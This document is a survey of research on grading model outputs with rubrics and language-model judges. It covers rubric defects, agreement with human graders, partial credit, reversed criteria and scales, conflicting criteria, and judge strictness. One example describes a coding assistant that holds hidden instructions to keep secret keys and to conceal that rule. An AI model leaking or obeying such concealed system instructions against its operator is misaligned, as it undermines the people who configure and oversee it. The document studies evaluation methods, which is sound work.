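| Redundant criteria | "Clear writing" and "Clarity of prose" | Redundancy rises by 0.64 |
| Easy to game | At least ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not | Content validity falls by 2.83 |
| Wrong aim | Academic citations required in a haiku | Content validity falls by 1.85 |
| Wrong weights | More points for the filename than for the recommendation | 16 of 17 measures unchanged |

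Aich and colleagues measured these effects on how a rubric looks to simulated experts, not on how well a judge using it agrees with people. Vague language and missing answer keys hardly changed the measures, though they are probably among the most harmful defects for agreement because they leave the judge to guess. Bundling requirements even made rubrics look more relevant, since a criterion that covers more of the task scores higher for relevance. Anyone who selected criteria by average relevance would therefore end up with bundled ones.

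A model that only reads a rubric isn't a reliable reviewer either. Aich and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect in each rubric or say there was none, and it was right 56.7% of the time. It recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and found none of the 60 with missing answer keys. A simple statistical classifier identified the defect in 75.0% of cases, but it had the advantage of receiving the differences between the damaged rubric and the original.

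A rubric's weights need a separate check. Aich and colleagues give the example of a memo on whether to freeze a project for external review. A sensible rubric awards 5 points for the right recommendation, 3 for a key measurement and 1 for the filename. A memo with the wrong recommendation but everything else correct scores 4/9, or 0.44. A badly weighted rubric awards 5 points each for the filename, the measurement and clear headings, and 1 for the recommendation, so the same memo scores 15/16, or 0.94.

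In 10 of 48 undamaged rubrics, the human experts tended to give higher weights to criteria that the simulated panel rated as less essential. Aich and colleagues treat this as a defect in the rubrics, but the panel could also be wrong, since it consists of one model playing five roles.

### Instructions for the judge

A well-written criterion can still get different verdicts if the judge is given different instructions. In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues tell the judge to rely only on what is explicitly in the document. Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch's software, lets an answer meet a criterion through context, tone or logical implication. Both use a separate call for each criterion, which a later section compares with a single call for all of them.

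Suppose the router answer had said, "Write down your Wi-Fi password first, because you will have to enter it again." This implies that the reset erases the saved settings. A judge following Autorubric's instructions would mark the warning criterion MET, but one following ResearchRubrics' instructions would probably mark it "not satisfied". Rubric writers who care about the difference should state in the criterion whether an implied warning is enough.

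Negative criteria cause more confusion than positive ones. In Autorubric, MET always means that the thing described is present, whether it is a requirement or a fault, and the software then subtracts points for faults. Under its instructions, an answer that mentions a mistake only to warn against it doesn't meet a negative criterion. Without this rule, a judge might penalize a medical answer for naming a dangerous home remedy and advising against it.

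*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 284 programming tasks with yes-or-no criteria written by professional software engineers, uses a more awkward wording. One sample criterion reads that a change "Does NOT introduce" a new dependency on `unsafe` code, which bypasses some of the Rust programming language's safety checks. The judge must answer YES if the change *does* introduce such code, but a judge that took the sentence literally would answer NO. The criterion would be clearer as "Introduces a new dependency on `unsafe` code", with YES counting against the answer.

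The three projects also treat partial fulfilment differently. ResearchRubrics has a middle verdict, while Autorubric's yes-or-no criteria do not. If Autorubric's judge answers "cannot assess", the user can leave out the criterion, count it as zero, give it partial credit or treat it as a failure. In SWE Atlas, a criterion that contains several checks gets a NO if any of them fails.

### Agreement with human graders

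HealthBench's developers compared their grading model with physicians and obtained a macro F1 of 0.709, according to Sharma and colleagues. For ResearchRubrics, nine experts and three model judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) graded the same 303 reports. Macro F1 between judges and experts ranged from 0.72 to 0.76 when the grading scale had two levels and from 0.53 to 0.57 when it had three. Sharma and colleagues note that their two-level scores exceed HealthBench's, but the graded texts, the judges and the proportions of yes and no grades all differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about which criteria are better.

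ResearchRubrics also concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. Its comparison can't support this, because the judges never answered a yes-or-no question. Instead, the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" in the three-level verdicts. Merging the two labels turns every disagreement between them into an agreement and can't create new disagreements.

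Invented verdicts on 100 criteria show how large this effect can be:

| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: satisfied | 38 | 8 | 4 |
| People: partially | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| People: not satisfied | 4 | 9 | 17 |

With three levels, macro F1 is 0.53. Merging the lower two levels raises it to 0.75, a change close to the one Sharma and colleagues report, although neither the people nor the judge changed any verdicts. The merger turns 15 disagreements into agreements and removes the middle label, which has by far the lowest F1 score.

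The entire published gain therefore comes from having fewer classes. Part of it is due to chance, since random guessing scores about 0.50 with two equally common labels and 0.33 with three. Kappa, which corrects for chance, still rises from 0.35 to 0.50 in the example. But quadratic weighted kappa is 0.57 with all three levels, because most disagreements are near misses. By that measure, the three-level verdicts match people's better than the merged ones do.

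A fair test would give some judges and people a yes-or-no question from the start and others a three-level question, then compare both sets of scores with an independent ranking of the reports. In the published results, the three research tools rank in the same order with or without partial credit. Google's tool scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without, OpenAI's 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's 56.6% and 48.7%. If we ignore negative criteria, these gaps imply that partial verdicts applied to roughly 12 to 16% of total weight.

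Sharma and colleagues also tested two changes to the wording. The experts' criteria often contained short examples, and removing them lowered agreement slightly but consistently. The paper reports that examples give a 3 to 4% benefit with two levels, but its detailed results show gains in macro F1 of 1.2 to 2.8 points with two levels and 2.5 to 3.6 points with three.

Lengthening the criteria made grading much less accurate. The researchers had a model expand each criterion into one sentence of about 100 words, with more examples, definitions and any "missing" information. Macro F1 for two-level grading fell by 19 to 22 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is barely better than guessing. The researchers conclude that automated expansion can't replace expert work.

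The result seems narrower than that, because the model was instructed to add content to the criteria. Many of the expanded criteria therefore probably demanded more than the originals and tested several things at once. The human graders presumably used the original wording, in which case they and the judge were answering different questions. The experiment is a good argument against adding to criteria after people have labeled the outputs, but it doesn't show how well a model can write criteria from scratch.

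Agreement was much higher on code. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 200 human verdicts on single criteria and compared them with the verdicts of three model judges. Kappa was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, with macro F1 between 0.89 and 0.94. Claude Opus 4.5 also returned the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of 510 items. The researchers attribute these results to criteria that test one thing and contain everything the judge needs.

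Careful review may also have helped. Three experts checked every task, and the researchers removed any criterion that at least two experts found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Code also lends itself to definite questions, such as whether a change deletes an old function. The sample is small and no experiment varied the wording, so it is unknown how much each factor contributed.

These criteria catch faults that running the code doesn't reveal. When Raghavendra and colleagues had models reorganize existing code without changing what it does, the models passed the tests in 60 to 80% of cases. They met all the required criteria about 15 to 40 percentage points less often, usually because they left old code behind or finished only part of the work.

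SWE Atlas passes an answer only if it meets every required criterion, and questions about existing code have an average of 10.5 required criteria. Even a small share of wrong verdicts can therefore fail many good answers, as with the ten-criterion answer in the first section.

Disagreement among physicians limits how closely any judge can match them on medical answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attributes 2.4% of the variance to the individual physician, 15.8% to the criterion and 81.8% to the particular case. Replacing a few unusually strict physicians would therefore change little. Missing information that someone could have supplied, such as a patient's age, raises the odds of disagreement by a factor of 2.55. Genuine medical ambiguity has no measurable effect (a factor of 1.01).

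This suggests that fuller conversations would help, but probably not by much, since missing information explains only about 3% of the variance. The quality of the answer explains a similar share, with physicians disagreeing most about answers of middling quality. Part of this pattern is mechanical, but one would also expect it when people have to turn a matter of degree into a yes or no.

### Matters of degree

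A yes-or-no criterion needs a threshold, and answers on the same side of it score the same. If the limit is 50 words, answers of 51 and 500 words both fail. Scores show even less of the difference between answers when an answer must meet every criterion to pass. One SWE Atlas question is about why an email service sometimes forwards replies to the wrong user, and it requires three observations from the running program. GPT-5.4 made two of them precisely but never tried the case in which no contact matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and met a third of the criteria. Both answers count as failures in the final score.

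Scales keep such differences, but judges often miss the exact level. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion. On four criteria with scales, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched the exact level only 38 to 58% of the time but came within one step 85 to 93% of the time. Kappa was 0.64 for factual accuracy and 0.72, with quadratic weights, for naturalness. A judge can therefore often miss the exact level and still judge degree fairly well. A language model wrote the reference labels, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

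Yes-or-no criteria also tend to favor longer reports. Most are met when something is present, so each extra paragraph gives a report another chance to meet one, and it lowers the score only if a negative criterion applies. In ResearchRubrics, longer reports from Google's and OpenAI's tools tended to score somewhat higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. Sharma and colleagues think this mostly reflects useful content, but they note that only an experiment that varied length while keeping the information constant could confirm or refute this.

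In their citation figures, Google's tool gave 111 citations with 81% accuracy, and Perplexity's gave 31 with 90% accuracy. Google's reports therefore contained about 90 sound citations and 21 faulty ones, while Perplexity's contained about 28 sound and 3 faulty. A criterion that asks for a source on a particular point rewards the sound citations but may never check the faulty ones.

Rubric writers can capture some differences of degree by using several thresholds, such as "Gives a source for at least one price" and "Gives a source for every price". This works for things a judge can count. It is much harder to set thresholds for how well a medical answer reassures a frightened patient without playing down the danger.

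## Whether judges apply a criterion as written

A judge can be given a clear criterion and still grade something else. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key from a file. The assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal such keys or mention this rule. It refuses, but explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion is whether the assistant avoids quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge wrongly answered yes because the assistant had kept the key secret, even though it had revealed the rule.

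Researchers look for such errors by comparing individual verdicts with trusted labels, or by changing the rubric for the same answer and checking whether the verdict changes as it should.

### Single verdicts against trusted labels

Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 outputs, each paired with one criterion. Of these, 1,615 are research reports, with criteria from ResearchRubrics, ResearcherBench and a similar benchmark. The other 843 are full logs of coding agents' work on a task. The reports average about 7,100 tokens (word fragments) and the logs about 49,400. Hired annotators and an internal group labeled every pair independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, a kappa of 0.81. The researchers settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence. They had already removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so the results show how well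 judges apply clear, verifiable criteria.

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, used models to label 3,486 verdicts on whether chatbot responses follow instructions. Four judges first graded each response on its whole list of criteria, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then graded each remaining criterion separately. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label and the item went into an easy set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' explanations and gave their own verdicts. The item went into a hard set if these two agreed, and the researchers dropped it if they didn't.

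The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, so a judge that guesses scores 50. The medians cover the 18 judges that Peng and colleagues tested, 10 judges on the easy set, and 12 on the hard set.

| Test | Who made the labels | Best judge | Median judge | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | People | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.0 | 88.9 | 51.6 |
| Coding logs | People | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) | 79.3 | 77.1 | 61.7 |
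| Instructions, easy set | Four models | 89.9 (Qwen3-235B) | 82.3 | 89.6 | 63.8 |
| Instructions, hard set | Two models | 84.8 (o3) | 71.3 | 75.9 | Not tested |

Scores depend on both the judge and the material. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, does little better than guessing on research reports. The judge gpt-oss-120b scores almost 90% on two of the tests but about 76% on the other two.

On RuVerBench, the human graders scored 94.5% for reports and 90.5% for coding logs. The best judges seem to match them, even though the comparison favors the human graders, who supplied the labels. If two groups agree on 90.4% of yes-or-no labels, and exactly one group is counted as right on each of the others, their average accuracy is 95.2%, however good or bad the labels are. Equally careful people who had no part in making the labels would probably score lower, so the best judges may be better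 than the comparison suggests.

Judges did much worse on the hard set of RubricEval, where GPT-4o scored 56.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%. But this set leaves out items on which judges readily agree, so its scores don't estimate how often a judge is wrong in ordinary use. Its labels are also less reliable. When two people checked 160 items from both sets, the labels matched theirs 85.0% of the time, so a judge that always agreed with people would appear to be wrong on about 15% of items. The highest-scoring judge, o3, helped to make the labels.

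Some kinds of criteria are harder for judges than others. For research reports, the median judge scored 94% on format, 89% on facts and 87% on logic. For coding logs, it scored about 81% on whether the agent did the task and kept track of its progress, but 76% on the agent's use of tools and its compliance with system and project rules. A criterion about tools may require the judge to check every action in a long log. The order varies by judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on logic for reports.

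Pan and colleagues found compositional instructions to be the hardest type in RubricEval. These have several connected parts, and the judge has to work out which part of the response a criterion refers to. The finding depends on the measure. On the hard set, 9 of the 12 judges had their lowest macro F1 on compositional instructions, but only 5 had their lowest balanced accuracy on them, and 4 had their highest. Skewed labels, which lower macro F1 but not balanced accuracy, may explain much of the apparent difficulty.

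Peng and colleagues also tested whether a judge can grade several criteria in one call. On research reports, the effect was small, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. On coding logs, all six judges lost accuracy, often more than ten points, once a call contained four or five criteria. RubricEval also favors separate calls. For short answers, though, making fewer calls may sometimes be worth a small loss of accuracy.

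Repeating the same call and taking the majority verdict also helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. More votes can't correct an error the judge makes every time.

### Reversed criteria and reversed answers

If a criterion is reversed and the answer stays the same, the verdict should change. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using criteria from 1,000 HealthBench conversations and reversed versions written by Mistral-7B. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of pairs of original and reversed criteria when Gemma 7B had written the medical answer, and in 32.2% when Llama 3.1 8B had. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a 2024 model with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the best judges of 2026.

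These figures are hard to interpret because a reversed criterion isn't always the exact negation of the original. Suppose "Tells the user to call emergency services" is reversed to "Tells the user not to call emergency services". An answer that never mentions emergency services meets neither criterion, so a judge that returns "not met" both times is right. The verdict has to flip only if the reversed criterion is the exact negation, "Does not tell the user to call emergency services".

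In most of the failures, the judge returned "not met" for both versions, which happened in 82.4% of the Gemma pairs and 64.7% of the Llama pairs. It returned "met" for both, which would be much harder to defend, in only 0.8% and 3.1%. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversed criteria by hand, but they don't report how many were faulty or how many were exact negations. The low flip rates could therefore come from a judge that ignores the criterion, from answers that don't address it, or from both.

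Their second experiment gives better evidence. They kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one answer that met it and one that violated it. Across 493 such pairs, the same judge got both verdicts right 37.7% of the time and both wrong 17.8% of the time. Tossing a coin would get both right 25% of the time. The judge was right on about 59% of the individual answers written to meet the criterion and 60% of those written to violate it. Some of the apparent errors may have occurred because Mistral-7B didn't write what the researchers requested.

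A balanced accuracy of 60% is poor but normal for a judge of this size. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.2% on the easy set of RubricEval. The result is a good reason not to use such a small model as a judge, but it is weak evidence about the judges that reach 90% or more on research reports.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy on HealthBench was between 0.80 and 0.88, which they take as a sign that the wording itself influences the judge. But even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria, because most answers will fail a criterion that demands an unusual detail and pass one that asks for general advice.

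### Renumbered scales

A judge that reads the descriptions in a 1-to-5 rubric should reach the same assessment whether the rubric says "1 = Excellent" or "5 = Excellent". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the numbers and leaving the descriptions unchanged. They converted each reversed score s back to the usual scale as 6 − s, so a 2 under the reversed rubric counts as a 4.

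Judges don't always give the same score twice, so Kim and colleagues also ran the original rubric a second time. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4o mini's scores matched 90.1% of the time across the two runs of the original rubric, but only 65.2% of the time between the original and reversed rubrics. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by 24.9 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, compared with 4.2 for GPT-5.4.

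The repeated run helps compare judges because it shows how often their scores change when the rubric doesn't. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 kept the same score after reversal at similar rates, 80.8% and 81.9%. When the original rubric was run again, Gemma gave the same score 97.7% of the time, so most of its changes after reversal came from the renumbering. GPT-5.4 gave the same score only 86.2% of the time, so most of its changes were ordinary inconsistency.

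The researchers tested seven judges on five benchmarks. The loss exceeded two points in 30 of the 35 judge-benchmark pairs. Gemma had the largest loss, 33.3 points, when grading on a ten-point scale. On the summaries, six of the seven judges were most affected when they graded coherence or relevance, and least affected when they checked whether the summary's claims followed from the source. Judges may rely less on the numbers when they have something definite to check.

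Averaging the scores from the original and reversed rubrics slightly improved the match with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, though some of this gain may come from averaging two runs. Kim and colleagues didn't test yes-or-no criteria, which have no numbers to reverse. A similar confusion could still arise when YES means a fault is present, as in the SWE Atlas criterion about `unsafe` code.

### When criteria point to different winners

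A judge can read every criterion correctly and still go beyond the rubric when it combines them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests this with TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of short answers to simple questions, with five yes-or-no criteria for each pair. In one pair, both answers say that 66 is larger than 11. Answer A includes two required supporting facts but is 19 words long because of added filler, while Answer B is 6 words long but omits one of the facts.

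| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct number | Met | Met | Neither |
| States that 66 > 11 and that the gap is 55 | Met | Not met | A |
| Uses the required format | Met | Met | Neither |
| Has at most nine words | Not met | Met | B |
| Contains the word "AZURE" | Met | Met | Neither |

Each answer meets four criteria, so they tie if the criteria have equal weight. If the supporting facts count double, A wins by 5 points to 4, and if length counts double, B wins by the same margin. The rubric gives no weights or order of priority, so it doesn't determine a winner.

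In the main test, the researchers told judges that an answer wins only if at least one criterion favors it and none favors the other answer. If the criteria conflict, as they do in this test, the verdict must be "underdetermined". The prompt prohibited weights, priorities and majority votes. Judges also received a list showing which answer each criterion favored, so they didn't have to read the answers.

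Six judges that don't reason before answering still picked a winner on many of the 1,345 conflicts. Mistral Small 24B did so on 9% of them, GLM-4 9B on 81%, and the other four on between 10 and 26%. All six were right on all 2,855 pairs without a conflict, so they could apply at least part of the rule.

Pan and colleagues repeated the test with the labels A and B swapped. In 577 cases a judge picked the same answer both times, and that answer was always the one that more criteria favored, although the prompt had ruled out majority voting. Many other picks depended on position. For 766 pairs, GLM-4 9B chose whichever answer was labeled A, both before and after the swap.

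Reasoning before answering almost removed the problem. Three judges that did this, including two of the original six with reasoning switched on, picked a winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. A harder version gave judges the question, the criteria and the full answers. With the rule stated, GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, picked no winners in 400 judgments on conflicts, while the smaller Qwen3-8B picked 84.

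When the prompt left out the rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments, even though its own reading of the criteria showed a conflict every time. In 119 cases it didn't mention the assumption behind its choice. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, which may explain part of the difference. Picking a winner may not be a mistake, since a person who had to choose would also weigh one criterion against another, but the rubric's author can't see which weighting the judge used.

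When rules in a list can conflict, numbering them isn't enough to show which takes precedence, because the numbers may show only a reading order. FARE's rules for retrieved code, for example, leave open whether an unnecessary workaround counts. A judge will probably decide this in its own way, and two judges may decide differently. One more sentence would be enough: "If a function doesn't need to change, mark it incorrect, even if editing it would help." TradeoffBench tests only a rule for withholding a verdict, not an order of precedence, but reasoning judges followed that rule so closely that they would probably follow a stated order as well.

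A clear rule for combining criteria doesn't help if the judge and people interpret the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of chatbot answers for which four people agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness favored different answers. They showed each pair in both orders and again told the judges to withhold a verdict when the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. Both followed the rule, but in these cases they had rated the answers differently on the criteria than the four people had, and so found no conflict.

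People differ from one another in the same way. The researchers applied the rule to 2,707 human comparisons in which it gave a winner. The rule's result contradicted a person's overall choice 0.6% of the time when it was based on that person's own ratings of the three criteria, and 28.8% of the time when it was based on the average ratings of three other people.

### Too strict or too lenient

Peng and colleagues read through the strongest judges' errors and found two main kinds. A judge may be too lenient, accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or too strict, adding a requirement that the criterion doesn't contain, such as a particular wording.

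The same judge can be strict on one task and lenient on another. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was lenient and accepted near matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict. A correction for strictness that works on one task could therefore make the same judge worse on another.

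These three judges also made mostly different mistakes. On average, their errors overlapped by 16% on reports and 21% on coding logs. A vote among different judges should therefore correct some errors that repeated votes from one judge can't.

Telling a judge to be strict has unpredictable effects. On coding logs, a prompt that demanded explicit and complete fulfilment raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Peng and colleagues ran this test on a fifth of their data, or about 170 coding verdicts, so part of each change may be noise.

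The largest gap in strictness between model judges and human experts appears in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to write plans for reaching a given scientific goal. Another model drew up ten criteria for each goal from a published paper. For each of 100 goals, three machine-learning experts from a group of 25 graded the plans, and the researchers compared their majority verdicts with those of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The judges agreed with 89 to 98% of the experts' verdicts that a plan didn't meet a criterion, but with only 22 to 49% of their verdicts that it did.

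The judges and the experts were applying different standards, so their disagreement doesn't mean that the judges misread the criteria. The judges' instructions made them check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, covering matters such as detail, justification, cost and overlooked flaws, and mark the criterion "not met" if the plan breached any of them. A plan with a 90% chance of satisfying each guideline, independently of the others, would satisfy all seven only 48% of the time. The experts generally accepted a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly.

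The experts found that the untrained model's plans met 74% of the criteria and the trained model's plans met 80%. On a larger set of goals, the judges' figures were 18 to 36% for the untrained model and 23 to 41% for the trained one. All three judges therefore agreed with the experts about which model was better. But if a plan had to meet half of its criteria to pass, the judges would reject many plans that the experts would accept.

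## Judging with no rubric, a general rubric and an edited rubric

A judge without a rubric still applies a standard, which the model learned in training and nobody has written down. To test whether a written rubric brings its verdicts closer to people's, researchers have the same judge grade the same outputs with and without the rubric, and compare both sets of verdicts with human labels. The result depends heavily on how people chose those labels, because if they used the rubric too, the judge without it has to infer the criteria they applied.

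### Instructions in increasing detail

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) is an early test that is now mostly of historical interest because its judge models are long out of date. It used three prompts. The first asked only for a rating of the response's quality from 1 to 5. The second also named a criterion, such as "logicality". The third added a definition of the criterion and a description of each score, taken from the guidelines for the original human raters. The ratings came from eight datasets of summaries, stories, conversations and solutions to problems.

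GPT-4 Turbo was the best judge. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.414 under the first prompt, 0.468 under the second and 0.469 under the third, so naming the criterion helped but defining it added almost nothing. Llama 3 8B, a much weaker judge, benefited from the definitions (0.256, 0.294 and 0.352), while Phi-3 Medium's correlation fell from 0.367 to 0.334 with them.

The results behind these averages varied widely between tasks. On one set of stories, rated for unusual qualities such as surprise, the average correlation across judges rose from 0.193 to 0.273 and then 0.340. The correlation for ratings of completeness stayed at 0.71 under all three prompts. Definitions probably help most where a judge's own idea of a quality differs from the raters'. The largest gain was on harmlessness, from 0.486 to 0.928, but it is hard to trust. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model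 predicts a text's words, correlated perfectly with the same ratings without any prompt, which suggests that there were very few ratings.

### A general rubric and one fitted to the case

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with stronger judges. It divides the logic of long research reports into eight criteria, such as whether the report contradicts itself and whether evidence supports its main claims. The judge sees two reports on the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

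Without a rubric, the grader just compares the two reports. The general rubric defines the eight criteria in the same words for every pair. For the edited rubric, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the question and both reports, then writes a rubric fitted to that pair. For each criterion, this rubric gives a question to ask, the passages to inspect, and a good and a bad example. It is close to a generated rubric because Claude uses no human labels, but Claude writes it from the outputs as well as the task.

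On a sample of 200 pairs, judges agreed with people most often when they had the fitted rubric, less often with the general one and least often with none. The order was the same across judges and sources of questions. However, the human labels came from three experts who had used the fitted rubrics, so a judge with the same rubric was given the same questions about the same passages. One judge, LogicJudge, had also been trained with fitted rubrics in its prompts, so removing the rubric also made its prompt unfamiliar.

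The experiment is good evidence that a rubric helps a judge reproduce verdicts people reached with that rubric, which is useful if those verdicts are the goal. It is weaker evidence that the rubric helps predict which report readers would prefer on their own. The design also can't separate the effect of fitting a rubric to the case from the effect of having a model write it.

Zhao and colleagues also had three experts compare reports under each condition and measured how well the experts agreed. The table uses Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The last column is calculated from the other two.

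| Rubric | Agreement between two experts | Fleiss' kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| General | 78.7% | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Fitted to the pair | 81.7% | 0.71 | 0.37 |

Most of the improvement came with the general rubric. The gain looks larger in kappa than in percent agreement because chance agreement also fell, from 0.53 without a rubric. If it had stayed at 0.53, the general rubric would have raised kappa to 0.55 instead of 0.67. Chance agreement would be 0.33 if the three labels were equally common, so the experts must have used them much less evenly when they had no rubric, perhaps because they rarely declared a tie.

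The experts agreed least on whether a report contradicts itself, although this sounds like one of the more factual criteria. Kappa was 0.35 under the general rubric and 0.42 under the fitted one. Contradictory sentences may be many pages apart, so one expert may notice the contradiction while the others miss it.

Even with fitted rubrics, the 16 general-purpose models that Zhao and colleagues tested matched the experts' majority on only 34 to 74% of pairs, depending on the model and the source of the questions. This measure is strict because a verdict counted only if the judge picked the right report in both orders.

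### When people and judges both use the rubric

*PrismaCoder* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that write code for charts and web pages, found a much larger gain. In its method, a model writes a weighted rubric for each request, with some criteria about the code and others about the picture it produces. To test the method on 100 samples, the researchers asked 20 people to each rate ten samples with a single overall score and ten others with the rubric, so every sample had two human ratings of each kind. Three judges scored all the samples both ways.

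| Judge | Alpha, overall score | Alpha, rubric | Tau, overall score | Tau, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the rubric makes judges agree more with people. But the human labels changed along with the judges' instructions, since the study compared the judges' rubric scores with people's rubric scores, and the judges' overall scores with people's overall scores. When a person and a judge both check whether a footer is dark and whether there are three teal buttons, and the same formula combines their answers, they will get similar totals. This would happen even if the totals had little to do with how good people thought the page was.

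Tau rises less than alpha, perhaps because only alpha is sensitive to the level of the scores. A person and a judge who rank pages alike can have a low alpha on overall scores just because one of them is more generous, and a shared rubric removes much of that difference.

One of the paper's examples shows how far the two kinds of score can diverge. A model had to reproduce a web page and drew the footer over the last button. The judge gave the page 78 out of 100 overall, although its explanation mentioned the misplaced footer. On the visual part of the rubric, the page met one criterion out of five and scored 0.18. Three of the four failures came from the footer, which broke the order of the page, wasn't at the bottom and covered a button, so the rubric counted one mistake three times. Some people would find 78 too generous, but 0.18 may be just as far from their opinion.

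Sun and colleagues do not compare the judges' rubric scores with people's overall scores. They have both for all 100 samples, so they could make the comparison without collecting new ratings.

Their training experiments avoid this problem, though they don't measure agreement with humans. The researchers trained the same model on two equally large sets of examples, one selected by overall scores and one by rubric scores. The model trained on the second set did better on every benchmark, by as much as 24 points on one charting language but only a fraction of a point on one test of web pages. The rubric scores seem to contain useful information that the overall scores lack. Overall scores may also contain information that rubric scores lack. For tasks such as reproducing a page, Sun and colleagues add an overall score to the rubric score during training to catch errors that the criteria miss.

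### Checklists for uncertain cases

A rubric may be worth adding only when the judge is unsure. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested this idea with yes-or-no checklists that GPT-4o wrote from the request alone. They generated the checklists in six ways: with a plain prompt, with a prompt from earlier work, by asking for half as many items, by asking for one and a half times as many, by asking for items that take likely answers into account, and by having the model criticize and rewrite its list.

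The eight judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge first graded an output ten times without a checklist, and used the checklist only if the ten verdicts differed by more than a set amount. The human labels didn't depend on these checklists, so the test avoids the main weakness of the two studies above.

Results were mixed when judges picked the better of two responses. Selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, where chance would produce two or three. The judge mattered more than the type of checklist. The difference was significant for all six types with GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, five with Qwen2.5 7B, three with Qwen2.5 32B and none with the other four judges. Using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges.

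When judges scored single responses from 1 to 5, using checklists selectively made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. For every judge, both the best and the worst results came from some type of checklist, with no checklist in between. The data may have been too weak to show a small gain, because there were only 250 responses and the human raters' scores correlated with one another at only 0.353 on easy requests and 0.519 on hard ones. In the paired data, by contrast, human annotators agreed more than 90% of the time.

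Furuhashi and colleagues then removed checklist items one at a time to see whether Qwen2.5 7B's scores moved toward or away from people's. In the checklists that had lowered agreement, removing an item brought the scores closer to people's about 40% of the time. Most of the changes were tiny, and removing an item with no real effect would still move the score one way or the other by chance, so this doesn't mean that 40% of the items were harmful.

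The researchers read the 204 items that seemed to do the most harm and considered 87% of them reasonable. Most of those resembled criteria that people had written for the same requests. The researchers take this as a sign that human ratings are inconsistent. Another of their examples suggests a different explanation, that an item's effect depends on the rest of the checklist, or on chance, as much as on the item itself. Four of the checklists for one request asked, in identical words, whether a rewritten email keeps a professional tone throughout. The item improved agreement in two checklists, lowered it in another and had no clear effect in the fourth.

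### One call, separate calls and added examples

Huynh and colleagues varied the form of the rubric in more detail. Their first dataset is student essays on three tasks, one asking for an argument and two for a response to a passage. One group of people had given each essay an overall score, and another had scored it on four or five criteria such as organization and word choice. The second dataset is the 250 responses that Furuhashi and colleagues used. Three experts had given each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about the parts of the request.

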